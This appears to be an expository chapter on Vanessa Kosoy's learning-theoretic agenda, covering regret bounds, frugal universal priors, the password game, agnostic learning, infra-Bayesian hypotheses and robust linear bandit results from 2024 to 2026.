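Kosoy has suggested that an agent could learn how to plan. Her "metacognitive agent" can run programs of its choice and observe their output, and it forms beliefs about computations as it does about the outside world. Running a program rarely causes lasting harm, so this kind of learning is almost free of traps. What the agent learns could then help it approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour where traps exist. Kosoy proposed this in 2023 as a research direction, without a performance guarantee.

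### What posterior sampling can do

If the environment has no traps, an agent doesn't have to plan for all its hypotheses at once. With posterior sampling, it only needs to find the best policy for the one MDP it has drawn, which takes time polynomial in the number of states. An unlucky draw loses some reward but also produces evidence against the MDP that the agent drew.

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) gives a bound for agents that start afresh every H steps. With S states, A actions and T steps in total, Bayesian regret grows no faster than H√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors. For 100 states, 10 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a hundred million steps, the bound is about 3.2 million, or 0.03 per step. The best earlier bound was larger by a factor of √S, which is ten in this example. Because the agent regularly starts afresh, a mistake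 can reduce reward only in the episode where it occurs. Kosoy noted in her work on delegation that most known regret bounds for reinforcement learning either rely on such episodes or assume there are no traps.

*Entropic Regret I* removes the need for fresh starts in deterministic MDPs without traps. Its bound depends on a dimension of the class and on the prior's entropy, which measures how many bits of information the agent lacks. Entropy can be much lower than its maximum for a given number of hypotheses. A prior with half its weight on one hypothesis and the rest spread evenly over 1,024 others has an entropy of 6 bits, compared with about 10 bits if all 1,025 were equally likely.

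A bounded agent can use these priors, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives three reasons they are poor substitutes for a universal prior. They exclude irreversible events such as falling off a cliff. They also usually have no preference for simple hypotheses. A table for 100 states and 10 actions contains 100,000 transition probabilities, and a typical prior over such tables gives no special weight to one that follows a simple rule, such as "each action moves the agent one place to the right". Finally, they cover only environments with far too few states. Thirty objects with ten possible conditions each have 10^30 joint states, and both planning and learning slow down as the number of states grows. Efficient methods exist for some richer models, including MDPs whose transitions depend linearly on a list of features, but Kosoy thinks all known ones have serious shortcomings of this kind.

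### The frugal universal prior

In 2023 Kosoy set out four conditions for what she calls a frugal universal prior:

- It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
- It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the lengths of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
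- If there are no traps, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the hypotheses with a good regret bound.

Solomonoff's prior meets the first two conditions, and a prior over small MDPs meets the last two. The prime-number lock shows that limiting simulation time isn't enough to meet the third.

An efficient learner can usually also be used to plan, so the fourth condition nearly implies the third. To plan for a known hypothesis, one can simulate it, train the learner in the simulation until it does well, and then use the learned policy. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) reduce planning to learning in their setting and use this to show that some learning problems are hard.

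The second condition uses "universal" more loosely than prediction theory does. In prediction theory, a universal mixture dominates a stated class, but nobody has defined the class of sophisticated models that apply to the real world. The condition also conflicts with the third, because the real world contains locks that no efficient agent can open. A hypothesis that describes such a lock in full detail has no feasible optimal policy, so a frugal hypothesis would have to describe it more crudely, perhaps as a box that stays shut.

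### The password game

The fourth condition asks for a good regret bound, and an obvious candidate has the form

regret over T steps ≤ constant × K^α · D^β · T^δ, with δ < 1

Here K is the length of the environment's shortest description, which measures how much the agent has to learn. D is the environment's diameter, the number of steps needed to travel between its most distant states, and it measures how long the agent takes to recover from a mistake.

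The password game described earlier rules out every bound of this form. It has no traps, since the agent can leave the state that gives a reward of 1 per step and start again. K and D both grow in proportion to n, the length of the password.

With 20 bits, the average search takes about 524,000 attempts, or 10.5 million steps. By then the agent has tried half the strings and, averaged over all passwords, missed about three quarters of the possible reward, or 7.9 million. With K and D both equal to 20, a bound of K · D · √T would be only 1.3 million. A larger constant could close this sixfold gap, but with 40 bits the missed reward is about 2,200 times the bound. Other exponents fail in the same way, because the search time grows exponentially with n while K and D grow only linearly.

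Computing power doesn't help, because the agent can get the information it lacks only by trying passwords. A preference for simplicity helps only if the password has a pattern. Fewer than 2^(k+1) strings have descriptions of at most k bits, so an agent that could try passwords in order of complexity would find a 20-bit string of alternating zeros and ones early. For a random password, the order makes no difference. A regret bound with a factor of 2^K, where K is the length of the hypothesis's description in bits, would allow for this search, but that factor is about 10^30 when K is 100.

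One response is to exclude such games. Ronca and De Giacomo studied a class of environments that includes them, but assumed that random actions have a high probability of reaching every state. This rules out the 20-bit game, where a random attempt succeeds about once in a million times. Kosoy considers the assumption too restrictive. She would prefer to treat the password as random, as a two-part code can, so that an agent that tries passwords one after another has no regret. She hopes for a regret bound that counts structure and noise separately, but it would depend on a contestable division between them.

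### Languages for large worlds

AIXI's hypotheses are programs for a universal machine. These programs can describe anything computable, but they can also use unlimited resources. Time limits work badly as a remedy, and Kosoy suspects this is because they have nothing to do with how programs are composed. She proposes looking for a language whose basic parts, and whose rules for combining them into large worlds, keep planning feasible.

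Kosoy's compositional polytope-MDPs combine processes in two ways. The processes can run side by side without affecting each other, or they can form a hierarchy of time scales, with fast processes nested inside slow ones. A workshop with thirty independent machines, each with ten conditions, has 10^30 joint states, but its description needs only thirty small tables. Kosoy states that the optimal policy can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description, which would satisfy her third condition. She also thinks the hierarchy offers a natural definition of instrumental value, the value of something as a means to a later end.

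But most parts of the real world affect each other. If one machine's output is another's raw material, the operation for independent processes does not apply. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists further operations and regret bounds as future work, so it is still unknown whether this language meets the fourth condition.

String machines have the opposite problem, because their full version is too expressive for planning. They are automata built from string diagrams, which are pictures from category theory of components connected by wires. The components can behave randomly, so the diagrams can describe MDPs. In the full version, a machine can also produce a new diagram and then run it, which lets the language express any Turing machine and makes planning as hopeless as it is for AIXI. Restricting the language, for instance by limiting how many levels of this self-extension it allows, might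 make planning feasible. In 2023 Kosoy listed as open questions which computations the restricted versions can express and which algorithms could plan or learn with them. A later note to the article cites a first study of expressiveness, which uses a variant called filtered string machines. A third candidate, infra-Bayesian logic, combines logic with sets of probability distributions, but technical difficulties have left the meaning of its full version undefined.

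Kosoy also finds it plausible that deep learning, especially the transformer networks behind current language models, already learns with something like a frugal universal prior. She gives no direct evidence. The argument for it is that networks learn from rich data in a feasible amount of time, so they must exploit some structure in real data. This is relevant to whether the prior is rich and allows efficient prediction, but it isn't evidence of a regret bound and doesn't describe the prior. If one-way functions exist, the prior must also exclude pseudorandom sources, or the network must fail to learn them. A rigorous theory of which patterns networks favour would provide a way to test the conjecture. Kosoy gives this work low priority because many academics already pursue it and a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable before anyone knows how to make them safe.

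### When the world is not among the hypotheses

Even a prior that worked for a bounded agent would leave out the real world. To learn efficiently, the agent needs hypotheses with feasible policies, which in practice means hypotheses it can simulate. The world contains the agent's own computer, along with many other computers and people, so simulating it takes more computation than the agent has. The true environment μ therefore has weight zero, and the inequality ξ ≥ w(μ) · μ reduces to ξ ≥ 0, which is true of any probability.

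A predictor keeps part of its guarantee, since its total loss still exceeds that of any hypothesis with weight w by at most ln(1/w). An agent has no similar guarantee for its reward. Suppose that under all its hypotheses, each button always gives the same reward. Button A gives 1/2. Button B actually gives 0 for the first hundred presses and 1 from then on. The agent tries B once, gets nothing and settles on A. Its best hypothesis then predicts every percept perfectly, but the agent gets half the reward it could.

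The problem is hard to avoid when the environment contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak cite the grain-of-truth problem, in which one player's best strategy can lie outside the class of strategies that the other player considers possible. Reflective oracles avoid this only if both players share an oracle.

A simplicity prior can help with prediction even when its hypothesis class doesn't contain the true environment. For example, no computable hypothesis generates the whole of a sequence in which an uncomputable source determines every odd-numbered bit and every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that a version of Solomonoff's predictor still learns to predict deterministic, computable parts of such a sequence. It remains open whether the result extends to parts that involve chance, to bounded predictors or to agents.

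### Regret relative to the nearest hypothesis

In what learning theorists call the agnostic approach, the agent only has to do well if some hypothesis is close to the truth. The target is a bound of the form

regret over T steps ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + T × (distance from μ to the nearest hypothesis)

An agent whose nearest hypothesis is at distance 0.02 from the true environment may lose up to 0.02 per step forever. The distance is zero if the true environment is among the hypotheses, and the ordinary guarantee then applies.

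How informative the bound is depends on the distance it uses. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments give to any event, is a natural choice, but it exaggerates small errors over long histories. For 100,000 tosses of a fair coin and of a coin with a 51% chance of heads, the distance is 0.998, because one can almost always tell from the total number of heads which coin was tossed. A bound that allows a loss of 0.998 per step is worthless, even though someone who mistook one coin for the other would hardly ever lose money by it. Zanette and colleagues proved an agnostic bound by comparing value functions, which give the expected reward from each state and action, instead of whole environments.

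Kosoy and Pathak describe how limited the agnostic approach has been so far. In ordinary supervised learning, some natural problems are easy when the truth is among the hypotheses and computationally intractable otherwise. In reinforcement learning, agnostic guarantees usually require an infeasible amount of data. In bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among options and no state carries over between rounds, they note that regret can grow with the square root of the number of policies the agent competes against. With a million policies, a bound like √(number of policies × T), where T is the number of rounds, is uninformative until T exceeds a million.

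Bayes-optimality doesn't seem to help either. As far as Kosoy can tell, a Bayes-optimal agent need not satisfy an agnostic bound, although it does learn every learnable class if the truth is among its hypotheses.

### Hypotheses that leave something unsaid

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, changes what counts as a hypothesis. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to every percept. An infra-Bayesian one may specify only some features of the world and leave the rest open. It corresponds to a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. The agent judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set:

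value of π under hypothesis h = minimum of V(π, ν) over all ν in h

In the sequence with the repeated bits, "every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it" is a hypothesis of this kind. It is true and takes almost no computing power to use, whatever generates the odd bits. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess can guess every even bit correctly and toss a coin for each odd one. If each odd bit is independent of the toss used to guess it, the agent is right 3/4 of the time on average, and no policy can guarantee more under this hypothesis.

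Regret compares the agent with someone who knows which hypothesis is true but not the details it leaves open. The guarantee applies to every true hypothesis in the class. If the odd bits are all zeros and the class includes that hypothesis, low regret requires the agent's success rate to approach 1. A vague hypothesis therefore sets a minimum reward, and a more precise one raises that minimum when it is true. At one extreme, a set containing a single environment is an ordinary hypothesis, and at the other, the set of all environments is always true but usually guarantees too little reward to be useful.

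This weakens realizability but still requires the world to satisfy at least one hypothesis. It also doesn't remove traps. On the two-button panel, the class with X and Y as separate hypotheses remains unlearnable. If we merge them into one credal set, the best policy is to toss a coin, which guarantees 1/2 and has no regret. But merging only lowers the target from 1 to 1/2, as replacing X and Y with Z did. The difference is that every policy has value 1/2 in Z, whereas always pressing A guarantees only 0 under the credal set.

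The agnostic approach fits into the same framework. For each ordinary hypothesis ν, define a looser version in which an adversary can replace ν with any environment ν′ but must pay for the distance:

value of π = minimum over all ν′ of [ V(π, ν′) + distance(ν, ν′) ]

The value of a policy π under the looser hypothesis is at most V(π, μ) + distance(ν, μ), because the true environment μ is one of the adversary's options. An agent following π therefore earns at least that value minus the distance when it acts in μ. Kosoy observes that learning the class of looser hypotheses amounts to agnostic learning of the original class. Recasting the problem this way also provides notions of Bayesian regret and Bayes-optimality that the agnostic approach lacks.

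Judging by the worst case suits zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player can treat the other as the adversary without modelling how the other thinks. Kosoy states that two such agents converge to a Nash equilibrium if they can randomise and their hypothesis classes contain the right credal description of the game. Neither needs the other's exact policy among its hypotheses, so they don't need a shared oracle. In other games, expecting the worst from the other player can rule out beneficial cooperation.

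### Regret bounds from 2024 to 2026

The first detailed bounds are for bandits. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced the setting, in which each arm has a credal set of possible outcomes. In one special case, Kosoy's bound on regret after N rounds grows like D²√N, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the dimension of the problem. This is larger by a factor of D than the D√N bound already known for that case. She left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve low regret. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory. According to Kosoy and Pathak, the extension covers reinforcement learning with a finite table of states, but it doesn't address computational efficiency either.

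Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient case, in which arms and outcomes are points in two balls and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome, and an adversary chooses the outcomes subject to those equations.

For example, suppose an outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1, the reward is y₁ + y₂, and the agent chooses a number x between −1 and 1. Under one hypothesis, y₁ averages 0.6x, and under another it averages −0.6x. Neither constrains y₂. If the first is true, choosing x = 1 makes the average of y₁ equal to 0.6, and the worst the adversary can do is set y₂ to −0.8, for a reward of −0.2. Choosing x = −1 could yield as little as −1.4. The agent has to discover which hypothesis is true, and its regret is measured from −0.2. Regret can be negative if the adversary chooses less harmful outcomes than it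 could.

The simpler algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible. The ellipsoid starts very small, so the agent begins with an optimistic view of the worst case. The agent plays the arm with the best worst case for n rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n of them. Each block that causes an enlargement may add up to n to the regret, while every other round adds about 1/√n. Over T rounds, the total is therefore about n + T/√n, ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 make each term about 10,000. In general, choosing n to balance the two terms makes regret grow like T^(2/3).

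A better version ends a block as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough. Regret then grows like √T, which is about 1,000 for a million rounds if we again ignore logarithms and dimension-dependent factors. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes. No algorithm can do better than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with the same lower bound.

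Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. One is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This limitation is serious because the probabilities of a finite set of percepts form a simplex, and most of the theory of universal agents assumes finitely many percepts. Letting the arms form a polytope with many faces or allowing a more complicated kind of equation also makes the problem hard. In each case, the agent can't efficiently find the best arm even if it knows the true hypothesis.

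Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class of bandits in which the best arm is easy to find once the hypothesis is known, but learning which hypothesis is true is computationally hard. Bandits have no traps, so this class has feasible policies for each hypothesis but no efficient learner. Kosoy's third condition for a frugal prior therefore doesn't guarantee the fourth, at least when hypotheses are credal sets.
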